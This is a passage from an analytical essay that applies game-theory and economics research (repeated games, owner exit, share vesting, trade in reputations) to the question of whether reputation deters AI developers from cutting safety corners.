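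The payoffs determine what share of users must be attentive for safe development to pay. Let r be the cost of safety as a fraction of what the developer gains from an adoption, and let a be the chance that the reliable outlet is right. The outlet's followers adopt a safe product with probability a and an unsafe one with probability 1 − a. Safety therefore raises a developer's chance of winning each follower by 2a − 1, and it pays when the share of users who follow the outlet exceeds r/(2a − 1).

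| Outlet's accuracy | Safety costs a quarter of the gain | Safety costs half of the gain | Safety costs three-quarters of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 83% | impossible | impossible |
| 75% | 50% | 100% | impossible |
| 90% | 31% | 63% | 94% |
| 100% | 25% | 50% | 75% |

An outlet's accuracy matters a great deal when safety is expensive. If the outlet is right 75 per cent of the time and safety costs half the gain, safe development would require every user to follow its reports. In simulations that began with equal numbers of each type, safe development broke down once safety cost more than about five-eighths of the gain, even when the outlet was 90 per cent accurate.

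Users also need a reason to follow the news. In one version of the model, an unsafe product harms a user twice as much as a safe one benefits them, and following the reliable outlet uses up an eighth of that benefit. Checking the outlet is then the user's best choice only when about 30 to 88 per cent of products are safe. If fewer are safe, users do better to adopt nothing, and if more are safe, they do better to adopt everything. This produces the cycles in which users stop checking and unsafe developers return.

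It also explains how the market can collapse. If nobody adopts anything, a safe developer pays for safety and sells nothing, so no developer has a reason to be the first to become safe. The outcome can depend on a small difference in the starting share of safe developers. In a version where safety costs half the gain, a starting share of 50 per cent led to continuing cycles, but 45 per cent led to a market with no safe products and no users.

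Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also simulated small populations in which users and developers occasionally try something new at random. These populations could recover even after starting with only unsafe products and no users, because a few experiments were enough to restart the process. That is encouraging for a young industry that new companies keep entering, though less so if the unsafe period has already done irreversible harm.

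The model gives every user equal weight, but Anthropic's revenue is highly concentrated. If the 31 per cent threshold applied to revenue instead of users, the 40 million small customers could not reach it even if they all followed the news and left after every bad report, because they supply only 26 per cent of revenue. Publicity would also have to influence some of the 11,900 large customers, who can afford to investigate suppliers properly but may find it harder to switch.

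### Staff usually see a lapse first

In the model, the reliable outlet pays to investigate developers and discovers what they did. Real journalists and evaluators often need someone inside the company to tell them where to look. Staff know when the company has cut a test short or ignored a warning, sometimes months before the public could see any consequences.

Staff can also refuse to work for a careless developer. Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, had joined because of its reputation for safety. According to City AM, two colleagues who stayed publicly supported parts of the criticism. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, but stressed that the risk from current models was low. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on overseeing advanced models, said in a personal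 capacity that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept developing AI.

Coxon criticized more than one developer, which limits the penalty. A resignation hurts a careless company most when the person joins a more careful rival. If staff think all the leading developers are reckless, those who leave may quit the industry, and no company gains by being more careful than the others. A few resignations are also little evidence of how a lapse affects hiring overall. Measuring that would require figures on how many candidates accept offers, and how many employees leave, before and after a lapse.

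Outsiders may also find it hard to judge a dispute between a developer and its staff. Suppose a developer dismisses a safety researcher who discussed a rushed test with an outside evaluator. The company says the researcher broke its rules on sensitive information, and the researcher says the company wanted to hide the problem.

Both accounts could be partly true. A developer has legitimate secrets, including security details that could help attackers, and it needs some way to enforce its rules about them. But outside evaluators can do little without information from staff, and employees who know that a colleague lost their job after talking to an evaluator may keep quiet about a problem, whichever account is right. If their silence halves the chance that a lapse becomes known, it also halves the largest saving from a lapse that the risk to the developer's reputation can outweigh.

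An employee who resigns in protest can draw attention to a problem, but outsiders then lose someone inside the company who might have noticed the next one.

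## What changes when owners expect to leave or the game to end?

The owner in the basic example gave up savings of up to 18 a year because the profits at risk would go on forever. Real owners sell, retire and close companies, and if customers can foresee the departure, the incentive to take care can disappear long before the owner leaves.

### A known last year

Suppose first that a developer plans to close on a date that only it knows. Its incentive to be careful fades gradually as the date approaches. In its final year it has no future profit to protect, so it takes any saving from a lapse, however small. A year earlier, it still has one year of profit to lose. With p = 10, d = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the expected loss from a lapse is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, so the developer turns down a one-off saving of 1 but takes one of 2. The expected loss is about 3.4 with two years of profit still to come, 7.4 with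 five and 11.7 with ten.

If everyone knows when the game will end, the developer has no incentive to be careful even in the first year. Customers expect carelessness in the final year, so they won't pay extra for care that year, and the developer earns nothing from their trust. It therefore has nothing to lose by being careless the year before, so customers expect carelessness then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first. Economists call this backward induction, which means working out what players will do in the last period and reasoning back from there. The result is the same whether the game lasts three years or a hundred. It also holds if customers are certain to discover carelessness, because the developer has no future profit to lose.

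Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, applied this reasoning to the price-war game that Kreps and Wilson later modified. A real manager would probably fight early on despite this logic. Selten called the conflict between logic and plausible behaviour "disturbing" and thought explaining it would require a theory of limited rationality.

### How a little doubt postpones the end

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) explains how rational players can cooperate even when they know the game will end. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns more than 1 and the other takes a loss. Defecting always earns a player more in a single round, so when the number of rounds is known, backward induction leads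 both players to defect in every round.

Kreps and colleagues then let one player suspect that the other can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and afterwards copying the opponent's previous move. As in the price-war models, this gives an ordinary player a reason to imitate a tit-for-tat player. If the ordinary player defected unprovoked, both would defect until the end and earn nothing. While many rounds remain, the ordinary player would lose more from this than they would gain from a single defection.

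They proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and the initial chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player but not on the length of the game. Suppose a lone defector earns 1.5, the victim loses 1, and that chance is one in ten. If the players don't settle for an outcome that both could improve on, the formula guarantees cooperation until 73 rounds from the end. If the chance is one in a hundred, the guarantee stops 703 rounds from the end.

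Kreps and colleagues acknowledged that these limits are loose and that the real period of defection may be much shorter. But the guarantee is of little use to a developer that makes one or two major release decisions a year and might change owners within five years.

The kind of doubt also matters. If the only doubt is whether one particular player enjoys cooperating, both players defect throughout, as before. Cooperation becomes possible again when each player has this doubt about the other, but it is only one of several possible outcomes.

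However, cooperation can continue even if the second player knows that the first is ordinary, as long as the first isn't sure that the second knows. Both then gain by acting as if the doubt were real. Similarly, business customers who privately consider a developer opportunistic may keep treating it as trustworthy for as long as that suits both sides.

### What people do in finite games

In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) tested how people behave when they know which round is the last. Students at New York University played 20 or 30 games for money, with a new randomly chosen partner for each game. Each game lasted four or eight rounds. Two cooperators earned 51 points each, and two defectors earned 39 each. When only one player defected, the defector earned 63 points and the cooperator 22 in the version with a small temptation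 to defect. In the version with a large temptation, the defector earned 87 and the cooperator 5.

The researchers also calculated how confident a player must be that the partner will cooperate in return before cooperating is worthwhile. The table shows this threshold and how often students cooperated from the sixteenth game onwards.

| Version | Confidence needed | Cooperated in first round | Cooperated in last round |
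|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rounds, large temptation | 100% | 19.5% | 3.2% |
| 4 rounds, small temptation | 41% | 45.2% | 3.8% |
| 8 rounds, large temptation | 41% | 57.1% | 4.0% |
| 8 rounds, small temptation | 19% | 88.2% | 3.0% |

Almost nobody cooperated in the last round of any version, when no penalty could follow. But some students still cooperated in the first round, and students cooperated more when they had more to gain from the rounds ahead. The two versions that needed the same confidence produced similar first-round cooperation, although one was twice as long. This suggests that longer games encourage cooperation because more is at stake, not because people find it harder to reason back through more rounds.

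With experience, students moved towards the behaviour the theory predicts, but slowly. They increasingly cooperated up to a certain round and then defected for good. In the eight-round version with the small temptation, the most common round for the first defection after a cooperative start came one round earlier with every ten games played. When the researchers simulated much longer experience, first-round cooperation in that version could stay above 80 per cent, while in the other three versions it soon fell below 10 per cent.

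Embrey and colleagues found the same shift towards cooperating first and defecting later in data from five earlier experiments with 340 people. One of these, Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used ten-round games. First-round cooperation rose from 36 per cent in the first game to 86 per cent in the last, while last-round cooperation fell from 14 per cent to zero. Andreoni and Miller concluded that the 1982 model predicted behaviour well. Embrey and colleagues think it explains less, because removing the most cooperative people from their simulations had only a limited effect on how fast cooperation unravelled.

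These experiments probably overstate how well reputation works in AI, because the players saw every defection immediately, while a developer's customers may never learn of a lapse.

### When nobody knows the date

Owners seldom know years ahead when they will leave, which helps reputation keep them careful. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that very slight uncertainty about the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible again. Backward induction cannot start if no year is certain to be the last. The chance of leaving still makes future profits worth less to the current owner.

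Let h be the exit probability, the chance each year that the present owner sells, leaves or closes the company. Assume for now that a departing owner recovers nothing, although in practice a sale may return some of the value. Next year's profit is then worth d to the owner only if the owner is still there, which has a probability of 1 − h. The discount factor falls from d to d(1 − h), and the value of staying trusted becomes

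V = p/(1 − d(1 − h)).

With p = 10, d = 0.9 and h = 0.3, the new discount factor is 0.63 and V falls from 100 to about 27. The largest saving that reputation can deter an owner from taking is d(1 − h) × q × V. With q = 0.2, this limit falls from 18 to about 3.4, the same as for an owner who is certain to have exactly two more years of profit.

| Chance of leaving each year | Average years as owner | Value of staying trusted | Largest saving deterred |
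|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no end | 100 | 18 |
| 5% | 20 | 69 | 11.8 |
| 10% | 10 | 53 | 8.5 |
| 20% | 5 | 36 | 5.1 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 27 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 18 | 1.6 |

The first few percentage points of an owner's yearly chance of leaving weaken the incentive most. An owner with a 5 per cent chance of leaving each year will stay for 20 years on average, yet loses about a third of the incentive. Patient owners lose proportionately more than impatient ones because more of what they value lies in the distant future. A 10 per cent chance of leaving each year cuts the limit by more than half at d = 0.9, but only by about a fifth at d = 0.5.

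Expected exit also cancels most of the benefit of growth, because a developer's future profits, however large, give owners a reason to be careful only if they expect to receive them. Growth of 5 per cent a year nearly doubles the limit for a permanent owner, but raises it only from 3.4 to 3.9 for an owner with a 30 per cent chance of leaving each year.

Slow discovery makes the problem worse. If a lapse takes five years to discover, this owner has only a 17 per cent chance of still being the owner, and the limit falls to about 0.5. Many harms from AI could take that long to trace to a decision about testing.

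Customers who knew the probability of exit could in principle restore the owner's incentive to be careful by paying more. But by Klein and Leffler's reasoning, the yearly profit needed to keep the owner from skimping on care to save 18 would rise from 10 to about 53. Few customers would pay that much more to offset the chance that the owner will leave.

The calculation also assumes that the chance of leaving is unrelated to the lapse. An owner who can cut corners and then choose when to leave may escape the penalty altogether. The same formula could describe a developer that expects far more powerful AI to end the competition, although that might also change what the winner stands to gain.

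### Do sellers get worse before they leave?

Online markets keep records of many small sellers, from their first sale to their last. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) tracked sellers on the auction site eBay, where buyers leave public feedback after a purchase. When sellers received their first negative feedback, their weekly sales went from growing by 5 per cent to shrinking by 8 per cent. Buyers therefore punished bad results, at least where they could easily see a seller's record and buy from someone else.

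Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave the site. Just before leaving, sellers also received more negative feedback than their lifetime average. We would expect this if sellers who planned to leave stopped taking care over their last orders because they would no longer need their reputation.

But the complaints could have caused sellers to leave. A seller who falls ill or has trouble with a supplier may send several orders late, collect complaints and give up, without ever having planned to exploit anyone. After the first negative feedback, further complaints also arrived 25 per cent faster. Sellers might have relaxed once they no longer had a perfect record to protect, or the problem behind the first complaint might have continued.

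To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to study exits whose dates were set in advance for reasons unrelated to performance. Chief executives who retire or reach the end of a contract come closer to meeting these conditions than eBay sellers do.

### Whose horizon matters?

A company can outlive everyone who works for it, but those people make its decisions. Suppose that each year a developer has a 2 per cent chance of closing and its chief executive has a 20 per cent chance of leaving. The executive receives 1 per cent of the company's profits while in office. Reputation would deter lapses that save up to 15 if the decision reflected the company's horizon, but only up to 5 if it reflected the executive's. The executive would therefore gain from a lapse that saves 10, even though the company would lose.

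Findings conflict on whether executives behave this way. Fang, He and Conyon (2018), in *The CEO Horizon Problem and Managerial Slack in China*, studied listed Chinese companies between 2003 and 2011. They found that a combined measure of inefficiency and the diversion of company value to managers increased in a chief executive's last two years. The magazine strategy+business describes research in which chief executives on fixed contracts invested much more at the start of their terms, while those the board could dismiss at any time invested much less throughout. This fits the difference between a distant end date and a constant risk of leaving, although companies that offer long contracts may also differ in other ways.

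Other researchers didn't find this effect. Butler and Newman (1989) compared companies whose chief executives were about to leave with similar companies and found no evidence of cuts in research and development. Cazier (2011) found none either. Gibbons and Murphy (1992) found that companies spent most on research and advertising in the chief executive's last year before retirement. Murphy and Zimmerman (1993) suggested that when spending does fall before a departure, poor performance can explain both.

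Boards may also prevent the problem, because pay committees can change a retiring executive's contract to discourage cuts in research. *CEO horizon problem and characteristics of board of directors and compensation committee* offers this as one explanation for the mixed results. But boards can most easily protect spending that appears in the accounts. They may have much more trouble noticing that a safety team ran its usual tests less carefully.

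Other people at an AI developer have different time horizons. Founders may expect to stay for decades, which gives them a reason to protect the company's reputation while most of their wealth is in its shares.

Employees often receive part of their pay in shares they cannot sell until later. This gives them an interest in the company's future, but it can also discourage them from disclosing problems. An employee who notices a lapse six months before they can sell could lose a lot of money by making it public immediately. After selling, they have less to lose by speaking out, but also less reason to care whether the company's reputation survives.

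Venture capital funds usually have a fixed life, often about ten years, after which they must return money or shares to their own investors. If a fund with three years left recovered nothing at the end, it would count only three more years of profit, and the limit for it would be 4.9 instead of 18. In practice the fund will try to sell its shares, so it cares what buyers will believe on the day of the sale. It may press for a visible safety programme but show little interest in precautions that buyers can't see.

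A developer's incentive therefore depends on who can overrule whom. A patient founder with voting control can ignore an investor who wants a quick sale. If departing executives decide alone, junior staff with longer horizons have much less influence.

### Selling some of the shares

An owner can avoid part of the penalty without leaving, by selling some of the shares. Suppose the permanent owner in the basic example skips a precaution and sells a quarter of the shares before anyone can find out. The buyers then bear a quarter of the expected loss. If the price rises only by the amount saved this year, the limit falls from 18 to 13.5.

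It falls much further if investors mistake the saving for a lasting improvement. At d = 0.9, investors pay 10 for every 1 of yearly profit they expect to last forever. The seller gets that higher price on every share sold, but gains only one year's saving on the shares kept.

| Share of the company sold before discovery | Limit if investors expect the saving only once | Limit if investors expect it every year |
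|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 10% | 16.2 | 8.5 |
| 25% | 13.5 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 9 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Even a small sale can therefore do a lot of harm if investors can see a company's costs but not how careful it is. Anthropic's existing holders sold few shares in its listing, so they passed very little of the risk to new investors then, though later sales could change this.

In *Equity Vesting and Investment*, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016) tested whether planned sales affect decisions. They looked at the quarter in which a chief executive's shares and options vest, meaning that the executive becomes free to sell or use them. Boards typically set these dates several years ahead, so the dates are unlikely to depend on current business conditions. Simply comparing executives who sold shares with those who didn't would not have isolated the effect of selling, because an executive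 who has seen bad news might both sell shares and cut investment.

When the amount of equity vesting in a quarter was one standard deviation larger, chief executives sold about $140,000 more in shares that quarter, 16 per cent above the average. Growth in spending on research and equipment fell by 0.2 per cent of the company's assets a year, about a tenth of what an average company invests. Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic earnings forecasts in the same quarter, and executives concentrated their sales just after those forecasts.

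The cuts might have been sensible if the companies had been overinvesting. Edmans and colleagues found no improvement in other measures of efficiency, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

Edmans, Fang and Huang (2022), in *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives*, studied share buybacks and takeovers, whose results are easier to judge. Using data from 2006 to 2015, they found that companies were more likely to buy back their own shares or announce a takeover when more of the chief executive's shares vested. Both can raise the share price at first. A one-standard-deviation increase in vesting shares raised the chance of a buyback in a given month by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 24.5 per cent. It was also associated with returns 0.44 per cent lower in each of the next two years. These effects are small, but they are in the direction the calculation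 predicts.

One of their examples shows how people can sell before a penalty arrives. In June 2012 Bazaarvoice, which sold software for customer reviews, bought its main competitor, PowerReviews. Its share price rose above $20, and its directors and senior managers sold $90 million of shares. In January 2013 the US Department of Justice sued on competition grounds to undo the deal. Bazaarvoice had to sell PowerReviews, and its shares fell below $7. Executives had written internally that the purchase would leave them with "literally, no other competitors", so they had some reason to expect trouble. No analyst's report after the announcement mentioned the legal risk.

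Tong and Zhang (2024), in *Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia?*, found that share prices fell when managers cut research to meet short-term profit targets, especially at companies with more sophisticated investors. But research spending is public. If a developer shortens its safety tests and reports only that the model passed, even sophisticated investors may not know about the change.

Making executives wait longer before they can sell their shares exposes them to more of the consequences of their decisions. In 2018 Britain's corporate governance code raised the minimum wait from three years to five. If a lapse comes to light after four years, an executive who could have sold the year before under the old minimum may still hold the shares and bear part of the loss.

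## Can a good name be sold, and who buys it?

An owner with a 30 per cent chance of leaving each year turned down savings of only about 3.4, but that owner left with nothing. When owners sell a company, the price they get depends partly on whether customers still trust it. A mechanic who plans to sell a garage in spring therefore has a reason to keep checking brake lines over the winter.

*Observable Reputation Trading* (Hakenes and Peitz, 2006) traces this idea to a 1990 model by Kreps. In that model, each owner protects the firm's reputation to pass it on to the next, so the reputation can outlast any of the firm's owners. But the model also allows an outcome in which the name is worthless because nobody expects the next owner to live up to it.

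### How much of the incentive a sale restores

Let k be the recovered share, the fraction of an intact reputation's value that a departing owner receives in the sale price. A year from now, the owner of a trusted company either still owns it, with probability 1 − h, or has sold it for k times its value. The discount factor was d(1 − h) for an owner who left with nothing. It now becomes d(1 − h + hk), and the value of staying trusted is

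V = p/(1 − d(1 − h + hk)).

The largest saving that reputation can deter is still q times the discount factor times V. The table again uses p = 10, d = 0.9, q = 0.2 and h = 0.3, and assumes that every buyer will eventually sell on the same terms.

| Recovered share | Value of staying trusted | Largest saving deterred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 3.4 |
| 0.25 | 33 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 6.5 |
| 0.7 | 55 | 9.0 |
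| 0.9 | 79 | 13.7 |
| 1 | 100 | 18 |

An owner who can sell a good name for its full value has as much reason to be careful as one who never leaves. But recovering half the value restores only about a fifth of the missing incentive, because each buyer also expects to lose half on resale, and these future losses lower today's price. Raising recovery from 90 per cent to 100 per cent therefore helps more than raising it from zero to half.

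A seller can get a high price for a business and still recover only a small share of what its reputation is worth. Suppose a developer's reputation is worth 100 and a large technology company pays 500 for the whole business. If the buyer mainly wanted the engineers and the models, it might have paid 480 even if customers had lost all trust in the developer. The seller then recovers only 20 of the 100, so the recovered share, k, is 0.2.

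Customers who leave after a sale also lower the recovered share. Hakenes and Peitz studied the sale of doctors' practices in Germany, where privately insured patients pay higher fees. They quote a guidebook for doctors that estimates that 30 per cent of these patients switch when a practice changes hands. If the buyer of an AI developer expected to lose 30 per cent of the reputation's value in this way and paid that much less, k would be 0.7 and the limit would be half that of a permanent owner.

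### Lapses that come to light after the sale

The figures in the table are for lapses that come to light, if at all, before the sale, so the seller loses the price as well as the profits. If lapses instead surface only after the sale, a buyer who suspects nothing pays the full 100, and an owner who leaves loses nothing. Only the 70 per cent chance of staying then counts, and the limit is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 12.6. If the owner is certain to sell within the year, the limit is zero.

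This gets much worse when lapses are slow to come to light. If a lapse takes five years to come out, and the owner can sell at full price at any time before then, the limit falls to about 2, compared with about 12 for a permanent owner.

A buyer who inspects the company can restore the owner's incentive to be careful. Suppose the owner is certain to sell next year and the buyer is certain to notice a skipped precaution. The buyer knows there is a one in five chance that customers will find out and the company will lose profits worth 100, so the buyer offers 20 less. Losing 20 next year is equivalent to losing 18 today, so the seller would spend up to 18 on the precaution, the same as a permanent owner. If the buyer has only a one in four chance of noticing, the seller would spend at most 4.5.

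Someone buying an AI developer can usually ask for documents that customers never see, including test results and records of security problems, so the buyer could judge how careful the developer has been better than any customer could. But if the developer never ran a test, there is no bad result to find, and a buyer in a hurry may not ask which tests are missing. Buyers also look mainly for problems that could cost them money, and they have little reason to pay less because of a lapse that would harm only other people.

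### Why a careless buyer may bid more

Even when a sale gives the old owner a perfect incentive to take care, the new owner may still be careless. In the basic example, a buyer who plans to take care and never sell would pay up to 100 for the reputation. Suppose another bidder plans to save 25 a year by dropping precautions until customers find out. That bidder would earn 35 a year, with a one in five chance each year of losing all later earnings. These earnings are worth 35/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 125, so the careless bidder can outbid the careful one.

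The seller in this case has a strong reason to keep the company's record clean, because the buyer who intends to ruin that record will pay the most for it. A market for reputations can therefore improve safety before a sale while harming it afterward.

*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is a name with a track record. Their owners differ in ability, and customers can't see when a name changes hands. Tadelis proved that people will always trade names under these conditions, even if everyone knows when the economy will end. But the model has no stable outcome in which everyone's expectations prove correct and only good owners buy good names.

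The first result follows from considering a market where nobody trades names. Every successful record would belong to the seller who earned it, so customers would pay more to sellers with such records. A newcomer could collect that extra pay by secretly buying a retiring seller's record, and the retiring seller would be glad to have the money, so trade would begin.

Filipovich (2002), in *Trading in Names under Moral Hazard*, explains the intuition behind the second result. A good name is worth more to good sellers because they can maintain it more easily, but they have less need to buy one because they can also build one more easily from nothing. If only good sellers bought names, customers would trust a bought name so firmly that a few failures would hardly damage it. Bad sellers would then find such a name very attractive, because they can't build one themselves and would take a long time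 to ruin it.

*The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2002) added a choice about effort. Sellers work for two periods and then retire. Good sellers succeed with a fixed probability, while opportunistic sellers succeed as often only if they make a full effort, which they would rather avoid. Customers pay in advance and see only the record attached to a name.

Without a market for names, opportunistic sellers make no effort in their last period, as in any game with a known end. With a market, a retiring seller can sell a successful name for exactly the extra income it will bring the buyer. A younger seller who succeeds can keep the name and earn the same extra income. Young and old sellers therefore gain equally from success and make the same effort. Tadelis calls these incentives "ageless". This is the best theoretical argument that owners who are about to leave will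 still be careful.

Trade in names gives retiring sellers a reason to work, but everyone's incentive may then be weaker than a young seller's was without trade. For example, suppose half of sellers are good, good sellers succeed 80 per cent of the time, and customers value a success at 1. If customers expect no effort from opportunistic sellers, the model's formulas give a successful record an extra value of 0.5 when nobody can trade names. If people can trade them, and good and opportunistic newcomers buy them in proportion to their numbers, the extra value falls to 0.33, because some successful records now belong to people who didn't earn them. This cuts younger sellers' incentive by a third.

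### Which reputations do bad owners want?

In *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2001), Mailath and Samuelson asked which reputations different kinds of buyers prefer. Their model has competent firms, which can choose to make an effort, and inept firms, which cannot. Firms occasionally leave, and competent and inept newcomers compete to take over the departing firms' reputations. Customers see results that depend partly on luck.

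"Who Wants a Good Reputation?" (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001) finds that a competent newcomer is most likely to buy an average reputation and try to improve it. An inept newcomer does better by buying either a low reputation or a very high one, which it then runs down.

The earlier example helps explain this pattern. In it, 95 per cent of a careful developer's years are trouble-free, compared with 80 per cent of a careless one's. Over ten years, a careful owner has about a 60 per cent chance of having no bad years, while a careless owner has two on average. The table shows how sure customers would be, after ten years, that the developer was careful.

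| Customers' confidence at the time of purchase | After no bad years | After two bad years | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.2% | 5 |
| 20% | 58% | 6% | 52 |
| 50% | 85% | 20% | 65 |
| 90% | 98% | 69% | 29 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 96% | 4 |

Care makes the most difference when customers are unsure about a firm, so a careful buyer can do much more with an average reputation than a careless one can, and will usually bid more for it. When customers are already 99 per cent sure of the firm, a careful buyer would gain almost nothing from taking more care, while a careless buyer saves the cost of care.

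This result is a problem for the argument that reputation keeps AI developers careful, because the developers with the best safety records would be the most attractive to a buyer who wanted to profit from such a record without maintaining it. But the result depends on failures being common enough that they could plausibly be blamed on bad luck. A single obvious scandal could destroy even an excellent reputation, and a buyer who expected one would pay much less.

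### Sales that customers can see

In all these models, customers don't know that the firm has a new owner. Tadelis warned in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* that if changes of ownership became public, the market for reputations could collapse and some of the incentives would disappear with it. Customers who know the old owner has gone may see no reason to trust the new one, and then nobody will pay for the name.

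Hakenes and Peitz showed that a good name can be sold even when customers notice the change of owner. Patients notice when their doctor retires and a new one takes over. Yet German doctors selling a practice advertise a large share of privately insured patients, and get a higher price for it, even though those patients may leave.

In their model, doctors are either good or bad, and patients find out which after one treatment. Patients see that the practice has a new owner but not what the new owner paid. A bad doctor who buys a good practice loses its most valuable patients after one period, while a good doctor keeps them, so the good doctor is willing to pay more.

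For example, suppose the patients of a good practice bring in 10 a year more than those of a bad one, and that a tenth of patients and a tenth of doctors leave each year. A bad doctor who bought the good practice would receive the extra 10 only once. A good doctor could instead start with the bad practice and slowly attract better patients, so the advantage of buying the good one shrinks by a tenth each year. Over an average career, that advantage still adds up to about 53 in extra fees. At a price slightly above 10, only good doctors gain from buying the good practice, so patients who expect a good doctor to be followed by another are right.

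The result needs several assumptions:

- A doctor's quality never changes.
- Patients recognise it after a single treatment.
- They know only about their own doctor, and nothing about the others.
- Switching costs them something, but not so much that they would stay with a bad doctor.
- Buyers can tell good practices from bad ones, either by knowing the old doctor's quality or by seeing reliable records of the patients.
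- Nobody discounts the future except for the chance of leaving. A good doctor thus treats the purchase price as a deposit to recover at retirement.

It matters most that patients learn quickly. If they took five years to recognise a bad doctor, that doctor could collect the extra 10 every year unless they retired first. That extra income would be worth about 41, so the price needed to keep bad buyers away would be roughly four times as high. A bad doctor might also resell the practice before anyone noticed. Hakenes and Peitz acknowledge that patients often can't judge a treatment even after receiving it, and that bad doctors may earn more at first by ordering unnecessary visits and tests. They expect such profits to make a reputation harder to pass on.

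The assumption about what patients know also matters. If everyone knew every practice's record, patients could all come to believe that bad doctors always buy good practices. They would then leave whenever a good doctor retired, so good doctors would refuse to pay for the name, which could make the belief true. Reputation could still survive a sale, but that would depend on what patients happened to expect.

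*The Reputation of an Organization and its Dynamics* (Wang, 2007) assumes that an organisation is nothing but a name, which each owner uses for one period. Everyone knows that the current owner has no connection to the previous one. Even so, in what Wang calls the second-best equilibrium, high-quality sellers own the names with good histories. Customers can then trust a good history because it predicts what kind of seller bought the name, even though earlier owners earned it.

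High-quality sellers outbid the others for a good name only if reputation rises after a success, falls after a failure, and disappears after a single failure if it was already low. Firms with the highest reputations keep them even after a failure, because they set honest prices that reveal the quality of what they sell. Wang shows that good sellers can end up with good names, but not that they normally do.

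Deb (2008), in *Essays in Economic Theory*, also assumed that customers know every name has just changed hands, and found that names typically separate competent firms from incompetent ones only partially. When there are two kinds of name, good and worthless, and a fixed rule for how a firm's results change its name, competent firms buy only good names, while incompetent firms use both kinds. Customers can therefore safely distrust a firm with a worthless name, but a good name doesn't prove that its owner is competent.

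For example, suppose half of firms are competent, and a competent firm that works hard fails 10 per cent of the time. Deb's formulas then imply that 45 per cent of incompetent firms buy good names, and that these buyers make up 31 per cent of all firms with good names. Competent firms still work hard because a success lets them sell a good name when they leave, but at a discount factor of 0.9 they do so only if the effort costs less than about 26 per cent of what a customer would pay for a guaranteed success.

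### Does trade in names improve quality?

Even if names keep their value, customers may be no better off. Filipovich used a model to test whether being able to sell a name makes retiring sellers more honest overall. In the model, some sellers always provide high quality and the rest do so only when it is profitable. Customers can't see when a name changes owners, and the economy eventually ends.

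Retiring sellers behave well only if a good name has a positive price. But if every seller provides good quality, customers learn nothing from a good name, so it is worth nothing. A good name has value only if some sellers cheat or if honest newcomers are more likely to buy it. Honest newcomers are not more likely to buy it here, because honest sellers have no special advantage in building or keeping a name. Older sellers can therefore have a reason to be honest only if some younger sellers cheat, and Filipovich found that this cheating always offsets the gain from the older sellers' honesty.

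Trade in names can also make sellers less careful. A seller who can buy a fresh name has less to fear from ruining the old one. Customers who know that people sell names also trust all names less, which reduces the reward for earning a good one honestly.

Filipovich contrasts this with earlier work by Fang, who found that trade in names could support high effort in every generation. In Fang's model, bad sellers never succeed, so one success proves that a seller is good. In Filipovich's model, a success proves little, but one act of cheating proves that a seller is opportunistic. AI safety is probably closer to Filipovich's model, because a year without a serious accident is weak evidence of care, while a leaked decision to cancel a test can be strong evidence of carelessness.

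Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, raise a different objection. Sellers in their model differ in ability and work for two periods before retiring. When they can sell their trademarks, customers pay less for a good record because the current seller may not have earned it. Successful sellers get this money back when they retire and sell the name. The total is the same but comes later, so everyone except the first generation is worse off if they discount the future. For example, at a yearly discount factor of d = 0.9, a reward of 10 delayed by one year is worth 9.

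Since a career pays less, fewer sellers enter the market. Marvel and Ye conclude that when entry is expensive, a ban on trading names makes society as a whole better off, because it encourages good firms to enter a market that would otherwise have too few. When entry is cheap, trade can help by discouraging weak firms from entering. Developing the most capable AI models is very expensive, so the first case would apply. But Marvel and Ye point out that their model leaves out effort, so it doesn't count the care a retiring owner might take to sell a good name.

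US law forbids selling a trademark without the right to make the product it identifies, though international trade rules allow it. The US restriction prevents the crudest way of running down a good name, in which someone buys a trusted label and puts it on a different product. A rule like this would do little about a buyer who took over a developer's name and models together but let go of the people who tested the models.

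### What outsiders see when an AI developer changes hands

Customers will usually know when someone buys a leading AI developer, because the sale will be widely reported, so the models with visible sales seem to fit better. But customers may not see what the new owner changes. If the company kept its name, its published safety undertakings and its best-known executives, hardly anyone outside would notice shorter tests, empty posts on the safety team or less computing power for safety research until something went wrong.

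These hidden changes cause the same problems as an unseen sale. In the earlier auction, the careless bidder would pay 125 because customers had only a 20 per cent chance each year of finding out. If the sale made customers, journalists and staff watch more closely, and the chance rose to 50 per cent, that bidder would pay only about 64 and the careful buyer would win with a bid of 100. The careful buyer has the advantage once the chance of discovery reaches about 28 per cent.

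The closer attention also has to last. Suppose the careless bidder knows everyone will be watching at first, and plans to take full care for two years before skimping to save 25 a year. If the chance of discovery has fallen back to one in five by then, the reputation is still worth 120 to that bidder. Two years of good behaviour after an acquisition is therefore weaker evidence of a careful owner than it appears, especially if the buyer knew outsiders would treat those years as a test.

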